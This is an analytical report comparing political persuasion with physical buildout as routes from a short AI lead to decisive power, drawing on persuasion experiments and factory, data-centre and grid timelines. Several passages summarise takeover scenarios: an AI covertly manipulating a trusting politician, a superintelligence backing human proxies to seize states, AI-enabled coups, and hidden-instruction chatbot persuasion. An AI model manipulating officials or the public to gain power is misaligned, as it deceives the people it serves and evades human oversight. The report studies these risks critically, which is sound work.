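# Is political influence a faster route from an AI lead to power than building factories and weapons?

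## What does it mean to turn an AI lead into political power?

An AI lead is the number of months it will take the nearest rival of a company or country to match its current AI capability. Some writers on AI argue that the holder of such a lead could turn it into power over states, and could do so sooner by persuading people than by building factories or weapons. Even if the political route is faster, it matters in practice only if it can produce that power before the rival catches up.

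Many of these writers see the end point as a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses to. Being ahead in AI is not enough for that. A better model brings in customers and may speed up its owner's research, but the rival keeps working and has an equally good model some months later. To keep an advantage past that point, the leader has to use its lead to gain something a rival cannot quickly copy, such as a large stock of weapons or the command of a government.

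### How long a lead lasts

Recent estimates put Chinese models about four to nine months behind American ones. Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap may reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. No one in this debate claims a lead of many years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a slowdown of many years for safety, and thinks it would need a deal with China because the American lead is far too short.

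Leads are short partly because followers draw on the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) attribute Chinese capability partly to domestic chips, talent and data, and partly to what China gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that American models give to Chinese developers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight by stealing a model or the secrets of its design. Parrack puts more trust in the American advantage in computing power, which is about nine to one and would take China years to close. The most durable of these advantages is therefore hardware, which counts against trying to skip the factories.

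A lead could also grow. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes a project that pulls far ahead of its rivals after its AI surpasses human experts at AI research. There is some evidence of such an acceleration from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.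 Faster research also does not widen a lead if rivals speed up too, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the same dynamic is starting across the whole industry.

### The argument in steps

No single author sets out the claim in full, but its parts fit together as follows.

1. An AI lead may last only months, so its holder must convert it into something durable before it closes.
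2. New factories, data centres and weapons take a long time to build, even for a builder with excellent plans.
3. Persuasion needs little new construction. It runs on software, phones and networks that already exist.
4. People in office already command factories, armies and budgets.
5. So a leader who wins over people in office gains the use of physical power without waiting to build it.

The steps leave out a premise that the conclusion needs, which is that winning over people in office and getting them to act is quick. The buildout lag is the time between deciding to produce a physical good at scale and having it in useful quantity. The political lag is the time between trying to influence a political outcome and that outcome taking effect. The claim is that the political lag is shorter. Showing that factories are slow does not establish this, because parliaments and ministries may be slow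 too.

The premise about existing software has the best support. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, points out that language models let political actors shape attitudes by producing large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, without elaborate psychological profiling of voters. AI can also reach officials. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from early 2026, gives the example of US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announcing in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network.

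The unstated premise is much weaker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that rapid technological progress does not speed up everything equally. People still think, talk and learn at their old pace, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. In one of its thought experiments, a century of technological change happens as it did, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. To a leader in AI, officials would be in roughly that condition. The leader could draft a thousand versions of a bill overnight, but the committee would still meet on its appointed day. AI might well shorten an engineering project more than a legislative session, which would shift the advantage towards building.

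### Who has made the claim, and how strongly

In a post on 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would surpass humans at persuasion well before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and added that the results could be very strange. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman was predicting the order in which abilities will arrive. He did not compare persuasion with building factories or explain how it would lead to control of anything, though people often quote him to support the idea that AI could gain power through persuasion.

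Several commentators whom Fox News interviewed that month were unimpressed. Christopher Alexander of the Pioneer Development Group expected AI to become very good at working out which content persuades people, how often to show it and when, much as digital advertising does. He dismissed the idea that hidden messages would turn people into zombies. Aiden Buzzetti of the Bull Moose Project thought a persuasive AI would be no different from a rhetorically gifted human, and called fears about it misplaced. Buzzetti's comparison is now dated, because Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems reliably out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations. Alexander's view that AI will gradually refine advertising is harder to dismiss.

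It is also close to what Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, expected. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), an essay he labelled speculation, Kokotajlo considered systems that could argue convincingly for any conclusion to any audience. He thought that progress would probably be gradual and slow and that defences would improve too, so society's collective reasoning would deteriorate, but not massively. On that view, AI persuasion matters a good deal over a decade but would help little if a leader had only until next summer.

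The 2026 post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes the boldest version of the argument. It argues that if people such as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte could take over states by political skill, a superintelligent AI could do so by choosing a human proxy, or better, several proxies, and backing whichever ones made progress. It adds that twentieth-century dictators could order the infrastructure and weapons they wanted, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. The heads of AI companies would be the obvious first targets, since they are inclined to think well of their own creations and control software that reaches almost a billion people.

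The author argues that persuasion would be enough, but does not think it would be fastest. The post mentions "far quicker paths", including research towards self-replicating nanoscale machinery. The examples also don't fit a timetable of months. The author concedes that Lenin spent years failing before a war gave him his opening, and replies that an AI could spend years failing too. That holds for an AI with no rivals close behind it, but not for the holder of a six-month lead. Stalin's command of the Soviet state also did not eliminate the buildout lag, since the first Soviet bomb test came in 1949, four years after he ordered a crash programme.

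Two other writers describe routes that start much nearer to office. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an AI that advises a busy politician wants to turn the politician against a longtime aide. The politician defers to the AI because it has been right before, for instance about an infrastructure bill whose dismissal cost the state $40 million in emergency repairs. Over about a month it builds a case from staff remarks, a think-tank report and constituents' emails, much of it AI-written. The author claims only that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, and doubts that it could convince them of absurdities. In a scenario by Alex Kastner, the head of an AI company rises politically through persuasion, where an earlier draft had a military coup. Kastner tentatively thinks an AI no better than the best human politicians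 would have a good chance of achieving this if it also knew what every actor wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way. Both scenarios begin after the slow work of reaching people and gaining a position, since the AI already advises a politician and the executive is already powerful.

### The efficient market for power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a conversation with the author's friend, who raised the most serious objection to its claim. According to the post, the friend held that "there is mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, bargains are rare because many traders are looking for them and the price moves as soon as someone buys. On this view, thousands of ambitious people are already looking for easy ways to get power, so few remain, and anyone who finds a new one sets off a reaction. The friend contrasted a society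 with a computer running the FreeBSD operating system, which can be fine one minute and hacked the next, whereas people notice strange events, adapt to them and push back.

The author grants that something like this has held historically, but says it has failed against political geniuses in troubled times. The author adds that revolutions are common, that people can engineer them to some degree, and that AI will cause its own crises through unemployment. The author also cites people who have wrecked their lives under the influence of chatbots as proof that existing AI can manipulate some adults, but admits that these people are probably more mentally ill than average.

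Despite this reply, the objection still holds fairly well on speed. Its claim is that someone may eventually seize power, but resistance will slow the attempt. If the opportunities come with crises, the holder of an AI lead has to wait for one or cause one. A commenter on the post added that if AI made people equally persuasive, many more would compete for power and it might spread out. The holder of the lead therefore has to use its exclusive persuasive advantage before rivals have comparable models. The objection is weakest where many officials already trust the same AI's advice at once, because people can push back only if somebody notices what is happening.

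### The four parts of political lag

Suppose a parent wants a pedestrian crossing outside a school. The parent needs two weeks to reach the right councillor. This is the access lag, the time needed to reach the people whose minds or decisions matter. The councillor has heard many such requests and begins to rely on this parent only after two months of accurate traffic counts. This is the trust lag, the time before those people rely on the source or adviser. The council's transport committee then takes three months to put the crossing on its agenda and approve it. This is the decision lag, the time institutions take to turn a preference into a binding decision. A contractor then needs four months to install the lights. This is the implementation lag, the time between a binding decision and its effect.

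The invented figures add up to nine and a half months. If the request came from an AI assistant that the councillor already uses and trusts, the access and trust lags would vanish, but the crossing would still take seven months. Persuasive skill mainly shortens the early parts of the political lag. It can shorten the decision lag where one person is free to decide alone, but it does little to shorten the implementation lag if the decision requires new equipment. An order to stop doing something, however, can take effect the same day.

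The parent has influence, the ability to affect what office-holders decide, while the council has authority, the legal right to decide. The argument above moves rather quickly from influence to authority. People with authority control factories and armies, whereas persuasion at first yields influence, which works only as long as the official stays persuaded and in office. Lenin and Stalin held power themselves, but a politician's adviser does not and has to win each decision afresh.

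### Leads of three, six and twelve months

From here on, this report measures both routes against leads of three, six and twelve months. Three months is slightly less than Mozilla's estimate of the Chinese gap, six months is between the two published estimates, and twelve months is longer than both.

How much capability such a lead represents depends on the pace of progress. METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. If two developers follow that trend, a lead of *m* months gives the leader a horizon 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long as the follower's.

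| AI lead | Leader's horizon relative to the follower's | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | about 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | about 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | about 2.7 hours |

The ratios between time horizons are more reliable than the horizons in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Models also appear to manage much shorter tasks inside companies than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's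 models manage internally, and 41 times as long as those Google's models manage.

The trend is also hard to apply to politics because it comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of METR's results on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which minister to approach, and when, is more like these tasks than like coding. A twelve-month lead may therefore mean a tenfold advantage in software and a much smaller one in politics.

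## How long do factories, data centres and weapons take to build?

How fast production expands depends on both the wait before a new plant makes anything and the rate at which output grows afterwards. Quoting only the growth rate understates how long expansion takes. If a product's output doubles every six months but its first factory takes nine months to open, a twelve-month lead includes only three months of production.

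### Robot and car factories

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited, money is no obstacle and only physical limits remain. They estimate that a new robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months at the fastest, though 10 to 12 is more usual. Most Western countries need two years or more. Their best precedent is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Assembling a car is mechanically closer to assembling a humanoid robot than most factory work is.

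Western firms could save time by converting car plants. A full retooling in the United States takes 6 to 10 months, and Ford's Louisville plant switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Conversion therefore lets an American firm build about as fast as a Chinese one, but it saves Chinese firms little time. On any of these figures, a three-month AI lead would end before the factory produced its first robot, and a six-month lead would end at about the time the fastest-built plant opened.

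Once factories exist, parts may run short. Most robot parts, such as cameras, batteries and bearings, are already mass-produced. The exception is the precision reducer, a gearbox between a motor and a joint that lowers speed to increase turning force. The robot in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type caps output at about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer goes into one. That is still about 30 times the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, so reducers would not limit production in the first year. They matter later, and more so if robots have dexterous hands, which need many more of them.

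In the study's scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027 and manufacturers spend much of 2028 building capacity. By the end of 2030, producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable. Five to ten million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck. The central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million a year. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year, because makers can expand output before they have purpose-built factories.

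These numbers are large, but they are for the third year. The study also assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run everything, and it leaves out robots that help build more robots. Denain and Rivière expect such robots to shorten their timelines, but only after the first few waves of production.

Car plants hold no stock of precision reducers, so the weight of material they process is not what limits how many robots they could build. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* makes a cruder calculation based on weight. It takes world car production of about 90 million a year, at 1,500 kg each, and assumes that car makers could turn half of that weight into 80 kg robots, which gives more than 800 million robots a year. The same article notes that car companies in the Second World War took years to switch to planes and tanks.

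### What wars did to production

Denain and Rivière also measured how sharply output rose when a war created sudden demand. The table gives their yearly growth multiples before and after each shock, with the later multiple converted into a doubling time.

| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
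| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Judging by the most comparable cases, a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The multiplier for rubber is well above that range, and the one for drones is slightly below it. For robots, that range implies doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged models and 10 to 16 months for mature products such as industrial arms.

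The last column can mislead when read alone. Rubber output doubled about every five months, yet the United States needed four years to build the industry from almost nothing, even with huge public funding and wartime urgency. FPV drones, small craft that a pilot steers through a video feed, have an unremarkable growth rate, but production started in artisan workshops with almost no wait and reached more than 2 million a year. Drones are therefore the weapon most likely to arrive in useful numbers within a short lead.

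Governments in the 1940s could also order whole industries to change what they made. The shell figure is probably a better guide to what a leader could achieve without such powers. At that rate, output would grow by about 30 percent in six months.

Major weapons take far longer. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. The US Navy ordered the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* in 2008 and received it in 2017. AI might greatly shorten the design work, but building and testing the carrier took most of those nine years.

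### Data centres, electricity and chips

An AI leader also needs data centres, since they determine how many copies of its models it can run. The best-known fast build is Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI completed in 122 days in 2024, after others had told it to expect 24 months. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that xAI put it inside a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, so it didn't have to construct a new building.

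Bigger data centres take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, estimated that sites would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. The forecast dates for reaching a gigawatt, all in 2026 or later, have held up fairly well. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put three sites at between 824 and 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone, which implies that all three had reached or nearly reached a gigawatt including cooling and other overheads. Completion dates have been less reliable. Over the same year, the projected completion of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

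After its roof is finished, a data centre also needs its interior fitted out, its racks installed and its network connected. Where Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. That step alone would use up a three-month lead and most of a six-month one.

Once data centres start to open, capacity grows quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in power capacity. Records are broken this often because companies began building many sites in 2024 and 2025, and these are now opening one after another. A leader with half-finished sites will soon gain computing power as they open, whereas a leader that decides to build today gains none until its own site opens.

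Observers disagree about how many data centre projects run late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gave typical build times of 12 to 18 months and reported a forecast by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could slip. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, objected that the figure mostly reflects speculative projects, often without financing or equipment orders. Evidence on projects that break ground supports that objection. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, examined 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that the median build was five months shorter than before. But delays are still fairly common among real projects. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reported that 26 percent of the 110 projects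 due in 2025 ran late.

Getting power to a data centre often takes longer than building it. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell of an American data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, while getting power to it takes four years on average. New power plants also have to wait to connect to the grid. In July 2026, the American Public Power Association reported Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures showing a median of well over three years from a plant's application to a signed grid agreement, and more than five years to commercial operation. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the median time in the queue at 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that timelines began to shorten in the first half of 2026, but even if a five-year process took half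 as long, it would still outlast any lead considered here.

Developers can avoid the queue by generating power on site, as xAI did in Memphis with trailer-mounted gas turbines. But large turbines are now scarce too. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) gives delivery times of five years. Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026) reports that the American manufacturer GE Vernova has orders for 116 gigawatts of turbines, with deliveries now running to 2031. GE Vernova is expanding production, but only to about 24 gigawatts a year by 2028, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*. Even at that higher rate, the backlog would take nearly five years to fill.

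Chip plants take as long to build as power plants. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Every AI chip that a leader obtains during a twelve-month lead will therefore come from a plant that already exists or is nearly finished.

### A worked example

Suppose a leader orders a robot factory on day one. The factory opens after nine months and makes 1,000 robots a month, slightly more than the robot maker Agility hopes to get from its RoboFab plant. Further plants and better methods then double monthly output every nine months. After the opening, monthly output at month *t* is

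1,000 × 2^((*t* − 9)/9),

and adding up all the output since month 9 gives the stock of robots. The first row of the table shows the result. The other rows change one assumption each.

| Assumptions | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-month wait, output doubles every 9 months | 0 | 0 | 3,400 | 28,000 |
| 9-month wait, output doubles every 3 months | 0 | 0 | 4,300 | 134,000 |
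| 6-month wait, output doubles every 9 months | 0 | 0 | 7,600 | 39,000 |

Over two years, the growth rate matters most, and doubling three times as fast yields almost five times as many robots. Within one year, the growth rate hardly matters, and shortening the initial wait by three months has a much larger effect. For the building route to work within a twelve-month lead, AI would mainly have to speed up construction, equipment delivery and grid connection, because rapid growth after those steps would come too late.

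### The case for much faster growth

All the times above come from an economy in which people do the work. Some researchers argue that capable AI would remove the limit set by human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, describes three stages.

1. AI directs human workers, for example through phones with cameras and microphones, and reorganises firms. Forethought guesses that output could rise about tenfold, with better workers contributing a factor of 2, better-run organisations 3, and people moving from office jobs to manual work another 2.
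2. Robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories, so growth feeds on itself.
3. Very small machines, which can copy themselves faster than large ones, take over production.

Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double in about a year at the start of the second stage. One of its two methods for reaching that figure compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturing produced a little under half the value of its physical capital, so it would need about two years to produce as much capital as it holds. Better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of 2 to 4.

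The other estimate is of how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A human labourer earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that works day and night at the pace of a good worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes rented factory space. Building new factories quickly costs far more, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour then lowers it to about one year.

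Both estimates include several adjustments in opposite directions, each by a factor of two or more, so their agreement is weak evidence. Forethought concludes in its appendix that initial doublings would probably take "a few years".

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has made a more detailed estimate. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. In a fully automated economy workers are just another product, so the economy can put all its output into expanding. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for the mix of industries with the highest growth rate *g* that satisfies

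*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* is the yearly output of each industry. *Ax* is the part that other industries use up, such as steel in cars. *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. The doubling time is 0.69/*g* years. With free labour and factories running as they do now, *g* is 0.61 a year and the economy doubles in 1.1 years. Adding the cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays slows growth, while running every plant around the clock speeds it up. These effects nearly cancel out, so *g* is 0.59 and the doubling time is 1.2 years.

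That is the speed of an economy already designed for growth, heavy with machinery and metals, whereas today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition and finds that electricity and other utilities, the best single proxy for the size of the economy, could not double within two years of full automation. With realistic construction delays, the first doubling would take about four years and the second about two more. Machinery and metals could double within months if new capital worked immediately, because they start from a small base. This would help a leader who mainly wanted weapons, though construction delays would slow these sectors too.

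The biggest risk to the estimate is its premise that AI and robots can do all physical work at reasonable cost. If robots and the computing behind them cost ten times as much as *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes, the doubling time at current factory hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Binder, posting as djbinder, concedes that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expects them to fall soon. He doubts that chip plants would be the bottleneck, because chips are a small share of the capital required, but says he has not investigated this in detail. Some jobs might also resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. This assumes that people can move freely into the remaining jobs, which is doubtful if those jobs need rare skills.

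The transition model also has a single planner who steers investment perfectly across 71 sectors. Real investors would hesitate, bid against each other and wait for permits. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion is possible but revealed very little about how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables establish that steel, machines and energy need not hold growth to a few percent a year, but not whether anyone will organise production that way.

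Even if Binder is right, a short lead gives little advantage. Binder calculates that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, a three-month lead over an equal rival gives 1.2 times the rival's output, a six-month lead 1.4 times, and a twelve-month lead twice as much. None of these advantages is obviously enough to dominate a rival, particularly one with nuclear weapons.

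A six-month lead would matter more if growth sped up. Forethought points out that rats, which have brains and can act on what they sense, double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions, and treats a doubling time of days or weeks as a limit that robots might eventually reach. At a six-week doubling time, six months would be long enough for a 20-fold increase. But Forethought also estimates that robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Starting from a doubling time of one year, that would take roughly one to five years, and the rival would have caught up by then. Forethought allows one exception, that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology directly, without an industrial expansion first, but nobody has measured how long that would take.

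### What needs no building

The buildout lag doesn't apply to machines that already exist or to software that runs on them. A developer that has trained a powerful model can run huge numbers of copies in existing data centres. Better software can also make old machines more useful. Industrial arms have exceeded human strength and precision for half a century, as Binder notes, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. A model that can control them would raise the value of every arm already on a factory floor.

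Existing factories can also run longer hours. In the transition model, running every plant around the clock cuts the time for the first doubling of energy output from 4.3 years to 2.4, not counting construction delays. Forethought's first stage, in which AI directs human workers, needs no new plants. It is the most plausible way for an AI lead to raise physical output within months, but the tenfold gain is a guess, and Forethought expects the pace to depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

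Persuasion avoids the delay for the same reason, but computing capacity still limits it. Until new data centres open, every copy of a model used to persuade voters or officials takes computing power away from research or paying customers.

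## How quickly can AI change people's minds, and how many can it reach?

An AI's effect on public opinion is how far one conversation shifts a person's views, multiplied by the share of people who have such a conversation in the time available. Experiments mostly measure the shift in views, because researchers pay participants to talk to the AI. Whoever holds an AI lead of three or six months would have to find their own audience.

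### How far one conversation moves a person

The experiments that Clark described, in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans, are the hardest test so far of how quickly AI can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policies. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes without knowing which it was, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

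Fifty-six of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another nineteen were professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations.

| Persuader | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
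|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| AI systems | about 13 | |

Forty-three debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It lost its edge only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. The difference between it and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

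The advantage therefore seems to come from the volume of information, and it depends on people being willing to read long replies. The experiments did not cover speech, and a listener in a meeting probably could not absorb 37 claims any faster from a machine than from a person.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same mechanism in experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Conversations with the models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

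Their results also suggest that an AI lead adds little persuasion per conversation. Training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the adjustments a developer makes after initial training, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as the weaker of those versions by having a second model choose the best of at least twelve candidate replies. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so later models could be much more persuasive. On this evidence, though, a rival some months behind could argue almost as well.

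AI models can be persuasive without being truthful. In the most persuasive combinations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues identified, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with AI models a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling them to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting it, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to take part. Such safeguards restrain a developer's customers more than the developer, which can remove them. But later corrections reversed the false beliefs, so a rival that noticed a campaign of false claims could undo some of its effect.

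### From opinions to actions

Gaining power usually requires getting people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to put their names and email addresses on real petitions about subjects such as voting reform and nuclear disarmament. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did.

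Effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the treatment in the first petition experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies to compare, and only 7.5 points between the best and worst strategies for winning signatures, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

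Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A leader in a hurry may find it easier to mobilise existing supporters, since they don't have to change sides. But signing a petition takes a minute, and these experiments did not test anything as demanding as joining a strike.

### How long the effect lasts

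Most of the change in opinion fades within the length of the AI leads considered here. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the debater and canvasser experiments after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

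A leader that changed minds at the start of a twelve-month lead would therefore lose most of the gain before the lead ended. It would need to persuade people shortly before they vote or act, or keep talking to them. Researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants knew they had a conversation to complete. By contrast, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a working assistant with web search, voice and a phone version, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

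- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- Another 1,106 used the same assistant without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

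Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

The covert arguments never reached 40 percent of the treated group, and the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of that group's conversations. After five weeks, when only a third of the group had seen a mention, the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Without these changes, reaching the same level of exposure would have taken about 11 more weeks.

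Some people never received the covert arguments, but this explains only part of the tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments moved those who did receive them by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation and 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas many covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the assistant an opening within the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to that group. They cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted a month.

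Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies. Their result is good evidence that one hidden instruction will not quickly convert a chatbot's users, but the study's design limits how widely their conclusion applies.

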